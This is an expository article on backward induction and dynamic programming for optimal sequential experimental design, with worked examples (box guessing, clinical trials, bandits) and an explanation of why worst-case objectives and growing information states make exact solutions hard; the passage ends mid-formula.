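# Dynamic programming for optimal sequential experimental design: backward induction over information states and why exact solutions are rarely computable

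## The problem of choosing observations one at a time

Sequential experimental design is the part of statistics that deals with experiments in which the investigator can use the results so far to decide what to observe next. In the basic problem, an experimenter chooses a fixed number of observations one at a time and then makes an estimate or a decision. The aim is to find a rule for choosing the observations that minimizes the expected error of that estimate or decision. Dynamic programming, a method for multistage decisions that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the early 1950s, supplies such a rule in principle. It finds the best last observation for every situation the experimenter might be in by then, uses those answers to find the best second-to-last observation, and continues back to the first. Statisticians also call this backward induction. The method is exact and very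 general, but for most experiments of practical interest the calculation is far too large to carry out.

### One number from an expensive simulator

Engineers often need the probability that a system will fail. Suppose a computer program takes a description x of the operating conditions (loads, temperatures, the thickness of a part) and returns a stress f(x), and the part breaks whenever f(x) exceeds a threshold u. If conditions in service vary at random with a known distribution, the failure probability α is the chance that f(x) > u. The obvious way to estimate α is to draw conditions at random from that distribution, run the program on each and calculate the fraction that fail. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010) calculate in *Sequential design of computer experiments* that if α is 2 in 1,000, getting a standard error of a tenth of α takes about 50,000 runs, or 35 days at one minute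 per run. At an hour per run, it would take nearly six years.

An engineer with a budget of N = 50 runs must therefore choose them carefully. The engineer does not know the function f, and so does not know α. A prior distribution expresses which functions are plausible before any run. Bect and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a prior under which the values of f at any set of points are jointly normal, typically with strong correlation between nearby points. The first design is a point x₁, and running the program there gives the outcome z₁ = f(x₁). Bayes' rule combines the prior with this outcome into a posterior distribution, which is narrow near x₁ and almost as wide as the prior far from it. After n runs the engineer has a history, the list (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ), and a posterior based on all of it.

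Once the budget is used up, the engineer makes the final decision, which here is to report an estimate α̂ of α. A loss function measures how bad an error is, and Bect and colleagues use the squared error (α̂ − α)². Because α is still uncertain, the engineer averages this loss over the posterior. The terminal risk is the smallest average loss that any choice of α̂ can achieve. Under squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean of α, and the terminal risk is the posterior variance. In other problems the final decision is a choice between two hypotheses, with a loss of 1 for a wrong choice, and the terminal risk is then the posterior probability of the less likely hypothesis.

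A policy is a rule that gives the next design for every possible history. The first design is fixed, because there are no data for it to depend on. The second is a function of z₁, the third a function of z₁ and z₂, and so on. An experimenter can write down the whole policy before the first run without knowing which later designs it will lead to. Each policy has an expected terminal risk, averaged over all outcomes possible under the prior. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected terminal risk that any policy can achieve, and an optimal policy achieves it.

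All of this depends on the prior. An experimenter who distrusts it could instead use the minimax criterion, which selects the policy with the smallest error on the worst possible f. Bect and colleagues mention this criterion but do not pursue it. Backward induction is much less useful for minimax problems. Stout and Hardwick (2006) point out in *Parallel Programs for Adaptive Designs* that the recursion works because an expectation over the whole experiment can be split into expectations over single steps, and many minimax objectives cannot be split this way.

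### Batch, greedy and optimal

The simplest way to use the budget is a batch design, in which the experimenter fixes all N points before seeing any outcome. Sometimes no sequential design does better. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considers two normal populations with unknown means and asks how to divide n observations between them to estimate the difference of the means. With n₁ observations from the first and n₂ from the second, the variance of the estimate is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, which is smallest when n₁/n₂ = σ₁/σ₂. If σ₁ = 3, σ₂ = 1 and n = 100, an even split gives a variance of 0.20, and a split of 75 to 25 gives 0.16. An experimenter who knows the two standard deviations can fix the better split at the start, since no outcome would give a reason to change it.

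Usually the experimenter does not know the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Robbins suggests drawing m observations from each population first, estimating the ratio σ₁/σ₂, and dividing the remaining observations accordingly. If m is small, the estimate is poor, and if m is large, too few observations remain to make use of it. He thought this dilemma was characteristic of every problem in sequential design. One practical compromise between a single batch and full adaptation is to choose K points at a time, which a laboratory may prefer when it can run K simulations in parallel. It must then choose each group before seeing any of that group's outcomes.

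An experimenter following a greedy policy adapts after every outcome but doesn't plan ahead, picking at each step the design that would be best if it were the last. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, reported that this often seems to give satisfactory results. He said "seems" because people seldom compare it with the optimal procedure.

A small invented example shows how the three differ. A laboratory must declare a shipment contaminated or clean, and the two are equally likely. It has two unlabelled vials. One holds a sample of the shipment, and the other is left over from unrelated work and has an independent, even chance of contamination. The technician has time for two of three operations: testing the left vial, testing the right vial, and looking up in the register which vial came from the shipment. The tests are always correct.

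Every batch design leaves a one in four chance of a wrong verdict. Testing both vials gives a certain verdict if the results agree, which happens half the time. Otherwise the technician has to guess, with an even chance of being wrong. Looking in the register and testing a vial picked in advance gives a certain verdict if it is the right vial, and otherwise leaves the same guess. The greedy policy does no better. It chooses each operation as if it were the last, so it starts by testing a vial, which lowers the error to one quarter, while the register alone would leave it at one half. After that, neither the register nor the other vial lowers the expected error any further. The optimal policy is to look in the register first and then test the vial it identifies, which always gives the right verdict. Looking in the register is useful only because it allows a better choice at the next step,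 so a calculation that stops after one step gives it a value of zero.

### Loss at the end and reward along the way

In the simulator problem, only the accuracy of the final estimate matters, so a run that ends in failure is no worse than one that does not. Robbins also posed a problem in which the outcomes themselves matter. A player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, chooses a coin for each toss, and receives a dollar for every head. Robbins wrote that in this problem "there is no terminal decision to make"; the whole problem is how to draw the sample. It is called the two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and the coins, treatments or populations to choose from are called arms.

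The two aims can call for different experiments. Suppose doctors know that a standard treatment cures 60% of patients and want to find out whether a new one is better. If only the final recommendation counts, every patient in the trial should get the new treatment, because giving a patient the standard one adds no information. If cures during the trial count, the doctors should return to the standard treatment once the new one has done badly enough, even though they will then learn little more about the new one.

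Stout and Hardwick describe the same conflict in clinical trials in terms of which patients a design serves. The greedy policy serves the next patient by giving the treatment that currently looks best. The bandit problem maximises successes among all patients in the trial, and the problem with a terminal decision serves the patients who come after the trial. Stout and Hardwick add that no design is optimal for all these groups at once. They also measure how much adaptation helps in the bandit problem. With two treatments, four patients and success rates equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a fixed allocation averages 2 successes and the optimal policy averages 2.27. With a hundred patients, the averages are 50 and 65, and adding a third treatment raises the optimal policy's average to 72.

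In a bandit problem the objective depends on the outcomes themselves, whereas in the estimation problem it depends on how much uncertainty remains about the unknown quantity. The bandit's many small rewards can be treated as a single reward at the end, like the estimation problem's single loss. Jacko (2019) proves in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* that, for any given policy, the expected total is the same whether successes are counted as they happen or all together after the last patient. Backward induction therefore applies to both problems, with a different value at the final step, and calculations for bandits are good evidence about how hard the estimation problem is to compute.

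Some bandit problems have simple optimal policies. Chernoff discusses a version in which the experimenter knows both success rates but not which arm has which, and starts with even odds. The greedy policy of always using the arm more likely to be better is optimal for collecting the most successes. The proof was surprisingly difficult, he says, and the result made this version a disappointing model for the general problem, because the experimenter never has to choose between immediate gain and information.

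### A fixed budget or the option to stop

In Chernoff's definition of sequential design, the experimenter decides, as data accumulate, whether to continue, which experiment to do next if so, and what to conclude if not. With a fixed budget of N observations that cost nothing beyond the budget, the first decision disappears because there is no reason to stop early. The experimenter can always ignore an outcome, and so cannot expect to do worse by observing it.

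If each observation has a price, the experimenter must also decide when to stop. Doing this well can save many observations. Stout and Hardwick report that guidelines for measuring a chemical's acute toxicity used to prescribe a predetermined sample of about 30 rats, while the adaptive procedures that replaced them typically need 8 to 12. The theory is close to that for a fixed budget. Robbins remarks that if the player in the coin problem has to pay for each toss, and may quit when neither coin seems worth the price, the result is a special case of a problem with three populations. Quitting is equivalent to tossing a third coin that is free to toss and never pays anything.

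Robbins explains why optional stopping is distrusted in ordinary hypothesis testing. Even if a test rejects a true hypothesis only once in a thousand times at any fixed sample size, an experimenter who keeps sampling until the test rejects will eventually reject the true hypothesis with probability 1. The decision-theoretic treatment addresses this by making the stopping rule part of the policy, so that the expected loss includes its consequences.

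### From sampling inspection to dynamic programming

In the first sequential methods, the experimenter repeated one kind of observation and chose only when to stop. In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig published a scheme for inspecting factory lots in which inspectors accept or reject a lot if the first sample gives a clear result and take a second sample if it doesn't. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald extended the idea to a decision after every item and called it sequential analysis.

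In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) consider problems in which one either stops at each stage and takes an action, which may be the wrong one, or continues sampling at a cost. They characterised the optimal rule under very general assumptions, but their explicit solutions cover two actions, random sampling and a cost proportional to the number of observations. Wald's 1950 book also allowed a choice of experiment. Robbins credits it with stating the problem in full generality and outlining an inductive method of solution, but adds that explicit recipes for problems of practical interest did not yet exist.

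The bandit problem has a separate, older history. William Thompson stated it in Bayesian form in 1933. Robbins, apparently unaware of this, arrived at it again from the frequentist side. He analysed simple rules instead of looking for the optimum. One such rule, staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails, loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run compared with always using the better coin. Picking one coin at random and keeping it can lose 50 cents per toss. Analysts had evidently attempted more than this during the war. In remarks collected by Jacko, the statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

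According to Jacko, the name "two-armed bandit" first appeared in Bradt, Johnson and Karlin's 1956 paper, *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations*. Bellman studied the same problem that year and called it the two-machine problem. Stout and Hardwick say the observation that dynamic programming could in principle solve such problems also dates from 1956. They contrast it with another publication from that year, which worked out only the first step of the optimal solution for three yes-or-no observations to show how complicated such solutions are.

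Bellman (1954) presented dynamic programming as an alternative to listing every feasible policy, computing what each returns and taking the maximum, which is often impractical even for a moderate number of stages and choices. In a two-armed bandit with N binary outcomes, for example, a policy must specify an arm for each of the 2ᴺ − 1 sequences of results after which a choice is still due. Four observations give 15 such choices and 32,768 policies. Ten give 1,023 choices, and the number of policies has 308 digits. Backward induction avoids listing the policies by settling the choices one at a time, starting with those just before the last observation.

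## Backward induction on the expected terminal risk

Backward induction computes one quantity over and over: the expected terminal risk that remains if the experimenter makes every later choice optimally. Call it Rₙ after n observations. Its value depends on what those observations were, so Rₙ is a function, with one value for every history of length n. Bect and colleagues define it starting from the end. After the last observation only the final decision remains, and R_N is simply the terminal risk, which in the simulator problem is the posterior variance of the failure probability α. For the earlier steps,

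Rₙ = min over x of Eₙ[ Rₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁ = x ],  for n = N − 1, N − 2, …, 0.

Here Eₙ averages over everything still unknown after n observations, and the condition xₙ₊₁ = x means the experimenter observes at x next. At n = 0 there are no data, so R₀ is a single number. It equals the Bayes risk, and the designs that attain the minima form an optimal policy. The proof is short, but it is easier to follow after an example.

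### One step of the recursion

Suppose Rₙ₊₁ is known for every history of length n + 1. Take one history of length n and one candidate design x. The experimenter does not know what outcome z the design would give, but can compute its predictive distribution by averaging the likelihood of z over the posterior. Each possible outcome would extend the history by the pair (x, z). The score of x is the average of Rₙ₊₁ over these extended histories, weighted by the predictive probabilities.

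After scoring every design in this way, the experimenter stores the lowest score, which is the value of Rₙ for this history, and the design that achieved it, which is the policy's next choice. Stout and Hardwick record the same pair for every situation that can arise in their clinical trials. The next round of the calculation, for histories of length n − 1, uses only the values. The experimenter can do all the computing before the first observation, and then only has to look up the design stored for the current history during the experiment.

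Rₙ₊₁ is calculated assuming good choices at later steps, so a design's score includes what it makes possible at those steps. In the earlier two-vial example, R₁ is therefore zero after looking in the register and one quarter after testing a vial, so the recursion selects the register.

### Four boxes and two questions

An object is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, numbered 1 to 4. A player may ask two questions of the form "Is the box number at most j?", where j is 1, 2 or 3, and receives true answers. The player then names a box and incurs a loss of 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. The boxes that remain possible are always equally likely, so when m remain, the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/m. This probability is the terminal risk, which is 0 for one box, 1/2 for two and 2/3 for three.

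One step earlier, the player has one question left. If boxes 2, 3 and 4 remain, asking with j = 2 singles out box 2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves an even guess between boxes 3 and 4. The expected risk is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Asking with j = 3 gives the same risk, and j = 1 is useless because the player already knows the answer. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for all six situations that can follow the first question.

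| Boxes left | Expected risk, j = 1 | Expected risk, j = 2 | Expected risk, j = 3 | R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The player needs only the last column to choose the first question. With j = 2, either answer leaves two boxes and R₁ = 0, so the expected risk is 0. With j = 1, a yes has probability 1/4 and locates the object, while a no has probability 3/4 and leaves three boxes, with R₁ = 1/3. The expected risk is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and by symmetry it is the same for j = 3. The smallest of these risks is R₀ = 0, so the optimal policy is to ask with j = 2 first, then with j = 1 after a yes or j = 3 after a no.

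A player who has to fix both questions in advance cannot do as well. Two different thresholds split the row of boxes into three groups, one of which must contain two boxes. The object is in that group half the time, and the player then guesses wrong half the time, so the best batch design has a risk of 1/4.

A greedy player, who chooses each question as if it were the last, may or may not find the optimal policy. If the first question were the last, all three choices would leave a risk of 1/2. For j = 2, the player would be guessing between two equally likely boxes, and for j = 1, the risk would be 3/4 × 2/3. The greedy player therefore has no reason to prefer j = 2, and ends with a risk of 0 after choosing it or 1/4 after choosing either alternative.

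Listing all the policies would also have worked here. A policy consists of a first question and a second question for each answer, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies, whereas the table and the final comparison take 21 averages. With three questions there are 2,187 policies, but the recursion takes at most 129 averages, even if the player treats every history separately. The recursion saves work by discarding many policies at once. After finding that j = 1 is best for boxes 1 and 2, it rules out every policy that makes a worse choice there. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) gives the same reason for preferring backward induction in large decision trees.

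### Why R₀ is the Bayes risk

The same recursion without the minimum evaluates a fixed policy. At each history, the experimenter averages the next values only for the design that the policy specifies. Hardwick and Stout (1995), in *Exact Computational Analyses for Adaptive Designs*, use the name "backward induction" only for this kind of evaluation and call the optimising version dynamic programming. With two treatments, the optimising version takes about twice as much computation because it needs the average for both.

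For a given policy, let Vₙ be the expected terminal risk from a history of length n if the policy makes all the remaining choices. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging over all the remaining outcomes together gives the same result as averaging over the later outcomes for each value of the next one, and then averaging over the next one. So if the policy chooses x next, Vₙ = Eₙ[ Vₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁ = x ].

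We want to prove that Vₙ ≥ Rₙ at every history and for every policy, with equality for the policy that the recursion constructs. At n = N, both sides equal the terminal risk because the value of a data set for the final decision does not depend on the policy that gathered it, as *ACTION-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) states explicitly. A policy affects only how probable each data set is.

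Now assume the claim for histories of length n + 1, and take a history of length n at which the policy chooses x. Then

Vₙ = Eₙ[ Vₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁ = x ] ≥ Eₙ[ Rₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁ = x ] ≥ Rₙ.

The first inequality follows from the assumption because averaging preserves it. The second holds because Rₙ is the minimum over all designs and x is one of them. Both are equalities for the policy that the recursion constructs, the first by assumption and the second because x attains the minimum. The claim therefore holds at length n and, by induction, at every shorter length down to n = 0. V₀ is the expected terminal risk of the whole policy. No policy has a value below R₀, and the constructed policy attains R₀, so R₀ is the Bayes risk.

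The argument shows that the constructed policy is optimal from every history, not only from the start, including histories it would never reach by itself. If an assistant carelessly opens the box game with j = 1 and the answer is no, the table still gives the best continuation. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, call a closely related property Bellman's principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the situation it led to.

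With continuous designs, a complete proof must also show that the minima exist and that the chosen design is a measurable function of the history. Bect and colleagues suggest showing this for suitable Gaussian processes with a continuity argument and a measurable selection theorem.

### Why feedback cannot hurt and randomising cannot help

Substituting the recursion into itself produces a single formula in which minima and expectations alternate. With three observations it is

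R₀ = min over x₁ of E₀[ min over x₂ of E₁[ min over x₃ of E₂[ R₃ ] ] ].

The minimum over x₂ stands inside the average over the first outcome, so x₂ can depend on that outcome. In a batch design the experimenter minimises E₀[ R₃ ] over x₁, x₂ and x₃ together, which moves every minimum outside the averages. This can raise the minimum risk but never lower it. In the box game, for example, after a first question with j = 2, a second question with j = 1 leaves a risk of 0 if the first answer was yes and 1/2 if it was no. With j = 3 these risks are reversed. A player who picks the second question in advance therefore has an average risk of 1/4 with either choice, while one who picks it after hearing the first answer can reduce the risk to 0.

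Huan and Marzouk reach the same conclusion without the formula. A batch design is a policy whose choices ignore the outcomes, so a search over all policies includes every batch design. The best policy may still tie with the best batch, as in Robbins's problem with known standard deviations. The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, and a poorly chosen adaptive rule can easily do worse than a good batch. Because finding the optimal policy takes so much computation, it would help to know beforehand how much feedback would improve the result in a given problem. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) lists easily computed estimates or bounds of this benefit among the things still missing.

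If a policy instead chose between x and x′ by tossing a coin, its expected risk would be the average of their scores, which cannot be lower than the smaller score. The same holds at every history and for any random mixture of designs, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. Randomisation has other uses in experiments, such as protecting a trial against a doctor's unconscious bias in selecting patients, but these guard against errors in the model, and the recursion takes the model as given.

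### Costs and the option to stop

If observations have a price, the experimenter adds the price c(x) of each design to its score. If the experimenter may also stop early, the minimum has one more candidate, the terminal risk ρₙ of making the final decision now:

Rₙ = min { ρₙ , min over x of ( c(x) + Eₙ[ Rₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁ = x ] ) }.

Prices and losses must be in the same units. Jones, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes linear analysis of risks in sequential optimal design problems*, write the recursion in this form and add conditions that the experimenter cannot control, such as the wind. In one of their examples, an aircraft measures gas concentrations to locate sources on the ground. The planners choose a flight path before they learn the external conditions, so a path's score is an average over both those conditions and the measurements.

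Suppose each question in the box game adds 0.3 to the risk. Guessing at once has a risk of 0.75. Asking one question and then guessing has a total risk of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Asking two questions has a total risk of only 0.6, because the player then knows the right box. The optimal policy therefore asks both questions, but a player who looks only one question ahead would ask none. If each question adds more than 3/8, the best policy is to guess immediately.

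Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove by backward induction that, for any fixed way of choosing designs, it is optimal to stop when the reward for stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing, assuming optimal stopping later. Many experimenters use a simpler rule and stop when some statistic crosses a fixed threshold. Cheng and Huan plot the reward from stopping at each stage in three simulated runs and apply a threshold of 1.8. One run stops after a single experiment and misses larger rewards later, while another never reaches the threshold and continues past its best point. This comparison is rather harsh, since the best stopping point in a particular run can be identified only in hindsight. But a fixed threshold also doesn't account for how many experiments remain and what they are likely to reveal, which the experimenter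 does know.

The option to stop cannot raise the optimal risk either, because the experimenter can ignore it. Jones and colleagues cite Morris DeGroot's 1970 textbook for the result that a sequential procedure has no greater risk than collecting all the observations and then deciding.

The set of available designs may change from step to step. *Optimal experimental design* gives the example of a fluid study in which the design is the shape of an obstacle in the flow for the first experiment and the position of a pressure sensor on that obstacle for the second. The recursion applies as long as both experiments inform the same unknown quantities. Restrictions are just as easy to include, because the minimum is then taken only over the permitted designs. Hardwick and Stout use this in trials with two treatments and a fixed number of patients. Giving each treatment to half the patients, in any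 order, maximises the probability of identifying the better one. They therefore use the recursion to choose the order that minimises a second criterion, such as the expected number of failures, and forbid a treatment once half the patients have had it. The trial can end as soon as no remaining result could change the conclusion.

### What the recursion needs

The calculation starts at the last observation, so the experimenter must know when that will be. The number of observations left also affects the choice of design. With all four boxes possible and one question left, every question is equally good, but with two questions left only j = 2 is optimal. If a trial might lose its funding at an unknown point, the experimenter can include the probability of that happening at each step in the averages. Without such probabilities, the recursion has no starting point. A greedy policy can be computed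 without knowing how many observations remain, which *Optimal experimental design* lists as one reason for its popularity.

Every average in the recursion requires the probability of each outcome under each design, which comes from a prior and a likelihood. For trials where each outcome is a success or a failure, Stout and Hardwick use the posterior mean of a treatment's success rate as the probability that the next patient recovers. With a uniform prior and three successes in four patients, this probability is 4/6, compared with the observed rate of 3/4. Without a prior, an experimenter cannot calculate this probability or start the recursion.

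The model must also satisfy Huan and Marzouk's assumption that choosing a design does not in itself change the beliefs about the unknown quantity; only the outcome does. This is true if the choice depends only on the recorded history. It would be false in a trial where doctors assigned treatments based on how ill each patient was but left that information out of the data.

The policy is optimal for the stated prior but may perform poorly under another. The evaluation version of the recursion can check this. Hardwick and Stout computed an optimal policy under one prior for estimating the reliability of a product made of two parts, then calculated how it would perform under different priors.

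Finally, the objective must be an expected loss, though the loss can be any function of the final decision and the unknown truth. For example, to minimise the probability that an estimate misses by more than 10%, the experimenter assigns a loss of 1 to such misses and 0 otherwise. The median error is not an expected loss, because the median of a set of outcomes is not generally the average of the medians of its parts.

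The terminal risk can also represent objectives based on information. Suppose the final decision is to report a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the report assigned to the true value. The best report is the posterior, and the terminal risk is then the posterior's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Minimising its expected value is the same as maximising the expected information gain, the usual aim in Bayesian experimental design. Rossa and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions, every loss has a matching measure of uncertainty, and an optimal policy for one is optimal for the other. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026) applies a single recursion to both kinds of objective, with squared error for measurements on a quantum bit and a logarithmic score for a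 radar.

### Why worst-case objectives break the recursion

A minimax experimenter considers a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single prior, and minimizes the worst-case expected loss over that set. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a small example in which backward induction fails. An agent must predict whether Y is 0 or 1 after observing X, which is also 0 or 1. The agent knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3 but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. Predicting 1 regardless of X has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution in the set, and no rule has a better worst case.

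Backward induction starts after the observation. Given X = 0, the probability that Y = 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, because the agent does not know how X and Y are related. The agent therefore minimizes its worst-case expected loss by tossing a coin, which gives an expected loss of 1/2. The same reasoning applies given X = 1. Backward induction therefore gives a policy of tossing a coin, with a risk of 1/2, although the agent could have secured a risk of 1/3 by ignoring X.

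The error comes from choosing the worst case separately for each observation. If the prediction after X = 0 is 1, the worst case is that Y is then certain to be 0, and the same is true after X = 1. These worst cases cannot both hold, because Y = 1 would then have probability 0 instead of 2/3. Grünwald and Halpern describe the two calculations as different games against a bookie who picks the distribution. In the first game the bookie must choose before X is drawn, and in the second the bookie can choose after seeing X. Backward induction solves the second game, but the original problem was the first. With a single distribution the bookie has no choice to make, so the games are the same and Bayesian experimenters never meet this difficulty.

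The recursion does work if the set of distributions is *rectangular*. In the example, this means that combining the probabilities of X from one member of the set with the probabilities of Y given each value of X from other members always gives a distribution in the set. The bookie then gains nothing by waiting. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) study a panel of experts, such as climate scientists, whose disagreements are resolved by choosing the policy with the best worst case. This rule can become inconsistent over time when some information arrives before the outcome, and they restore consistency by enlarging the panel until its set of beliefs is rectangular.

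Enlarging the set, however, discards information. The smallest rectangular set in Grünwald and Halpern's example contains every distribution on X and Y, so the agent can no longer use the knowledge that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. Something similar happens in an ordinary experiment where a treatment has an unknown but constant success rate. The possible distributions do not form a rectangular set. A rectangular set would also have to allow the rate to change after each patient in response to earlier results, and then earlier patients would reveal little about later ones.

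Randomising can also help under a worst-case objective. In the box game with only one question, any deterministic policy is certain to guess wrong for at least one position of the object. A player who asks with j = 2 and then picks at random between the two remaining boxes is wrong with probability 1/2 wherever the object is.

Backward induction can still sometimes be used for minimax problems. Grünwald and Halpern show that in finite problems, a minimax rule also minimises the expected loss under some single distribution, at least if mixtures of the distributions in the set are allowed. In their example, this distribution makes X and Y independent. An experimenter who knew the distribution in advance could use it as a prior, but finding it is a separate and often difficult problem, and other rules that are optimal for the same prior may do worse in the worst case.

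Hardwick and Stout take a more practical approach in their clinical trials. They optimise a policy under an ordinary prior, then calculate its lowest probability of selecting the better treatment over all pairs of success rates that differ by at least a chosen amount δ. For a fixed policy and pair of rates, this probability is an ordinary expectation, so the evaluation recursion can compute it. The minimum always occurs where the rates differ by exactly δ, so they only need to search along a line, though they still have to repeat the evaluation at many points on it.

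## What the information state is and why it grows

The recursion gives Rₙ a value for every history of length n, and histories get longer with every observation. In the simulator problem, each run adds the d coordinates of the point the engineer chose and one number for the outcome. Bect and colleagues point out that the history has n(d + 1) coordinates after n runs. With three operating conditions and a budget of 50 runs, the engineer chooses the last point after seeing 49 runs, or 196 numbers. The recursion has to find the best last point for every combination of values those numbers could take.

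An information state is a summary of the history that is enough to choose all later designs optimally. The history itself qualifies, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls it the complete information state in a general theory of decisions based only on imperfect observations. A shorter summary makes Rₙ a function of fewer variables. If many histories share the same summary, the experimenter has to solve the problem only once for all of them.

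### What a summary has to contain

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives two conditions for a summary of the history to be an information state. First, the summary and the chosen design must determine the expected loss or cost at each step. Second, they must determine the probabilities of the next summary, so that knowing the rest of the history would not change those probabilities. If both conditions hold, backward induction works on the summaries exactly as it does on histories.

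In the box game, a player can calculate the terminal risk from the number of boxes still possible, but needs to know which boxes they are to predict the effect of a question. With two boxes left, asking whether the object's box number is at most 1 locates the object if the boxes are 1 and 2, but is useless if they are 2 and 3. The first and last remaining boxes are enough for both calculations, so the player can forget the earlier questions.

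### Why the posterior can replace the history

In most experiments, the posterior distribution b of the unknown quantity θ after n observations satisfies both conditions. The terminal risk R_N depends on the history only through the posterior. At earlier steps, the experimenter finds the predictive probability of each outcome z under design x by averaging the likelihood p(z | θ, x) over b. Bayes' rule then gives the next posterior b′, with b′(θ) proportional to b(θ) p(z | θ, x). Neither calculation uses anything from the history except b. So if Rₙ₊₁ depends only on the posterior, the score of every design at step n does too, and so does the lowest score, Rₙ. By induction, this is true at every step, so the experimenter can discard the list of past runs and keep only b and the number of observations left.

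This argument assumes that, for a given θ, the probability of an outcome depends only on the current design. The assumption fails if a sensor drifts, so that consecutive readings have similar errors, or if one treatment changes a patient's response to the next. The experimenter can usually restore it by treating the current drift as another unknown, or by recording the last treatment alongside the posterior.

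A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that gives the same posterior as the full data. The Bayesian definition in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) requires this for every prior, so an experimenter who changes the prior can keep the same summary.

For some objectives, the information state can be smaller than the posterior. In Robbins's problem of estimating the difference between two normal means with known standard deviations, the terminal risk under a normal prior depends only on the number of observations from each population. Those two counts are an information state, although the posterior also depends on the outcomes. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing*, find a similar reduction for online trials, where a company assigns each arriving user to an old or a new version of its product. They minimise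 an upper bound on the error of the estimated difference between the versions, allowing for mistakes in the regression model. To a close approximation, this bound depends on the past only through two running totals, which measure how far the two groups differ in their users' characteristics and in nonlinear functions of those characteristics. With p characteristics and L functions, the state has p + L numbers however many users have arrived.

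### When past designs matter in themselves

The posterior is sometimes not enough to serve as the state, because later choices may also depend on the condition in which earlier ones left the equipment or the trial. Huan and Marzouk therefore divide the state into a belief state, which is the posterior, and a physical state, which is everything else relevant to the decision. If a vehicle carries the sensor and travel uses fuel, the physical state includes the vehicle's position. Two drivers with the same posterior may need to go to different places because one of them is already close to an informative site. If changing from one treatment or machine setting to another costs money, the state must include the current setting. In a trial with k arms, this can multiply the number of states by k.

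*A program for sequential allocation of three Bernoulli populations* (Hardwick, Oehmke and Stout, 1999) describes a program that finds optimal policies for three treatments that each either succeed or fail. Its state is the number of successes and failures on each treatment, so the final loss must be a function of these counts. The counts don't determine the longest run of consecutive patients on one treatment, so a loss that depends on that length would require a larger state, for example one that also includes the current treatment, the length of the current run and the longest run so far.

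Delayed responses matter more in practice. In a cancer trial, the hoped-for outcome is long survival, so doctors must treat new patients before they know how earlier ones have done. The state then has to include the patients whose results are outstanding. Hardwick and colleagues say that six numbers are enough for some models with two treatments, such as the counts of successes, failures and waiting patients on each treatment. This works if the time a patient has already waited doesn't help predict the result or when it will arrive. Otherwise the state must also include the waiting times, which soon make it much larger.

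### When the posterior fits in a few numbers

A Bernoulli arm produces a success with unknown probability θ and a failure otherwise. Any sequence of s successes and f failures has likelihood θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, whatever their order, so the two counts determine the posterior under any prior. The usual choice is a beta prior, with density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. This prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior always belongs to the same family, in this case a beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + f. Conjugacy simplifies the arithmetic, since the next outcome is a success with probability (a + s)/(a + b + s + f).

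Because the counts are whole numbers, a computer can list every state. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) uses this to calculate optimal stopping rules for two-treatment trials without discretisation error. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method for normal outcomes, which needs numerical integration on a grid because the state is continuous.

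The posterior for a normal mean is just as compact. Suppose each observation equals an unknown mean μ plus normal noise with known variance σ², and the prior for μ is normal with mean m and variance v. After an outcome z, the posterior is normal with variance v′ and mean m′, where

1/v′ = 1/v + 1/σ²  and  m′ = v′(m/v + z/σ²).

For example, if m = 0, v = 4, σ² = 4 and z = 3, the new variance is 2 and the new mean is 1.5. Two numbers describe the posterior after any number of observations. The outcomes do not affect the variance, so the experimenter can calculate it in advance, and only the mean remains uncertain.

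In linear regression, the outcome is z = x·β plus noise, where x is a list of p numbers that the experimenter controls, β is a list of p unknown coefficients, and x·β is the sum of their products. With normal noise of known variance σ², an observation contributes

( z (x·β) − ½(x·β)² ) / σ²

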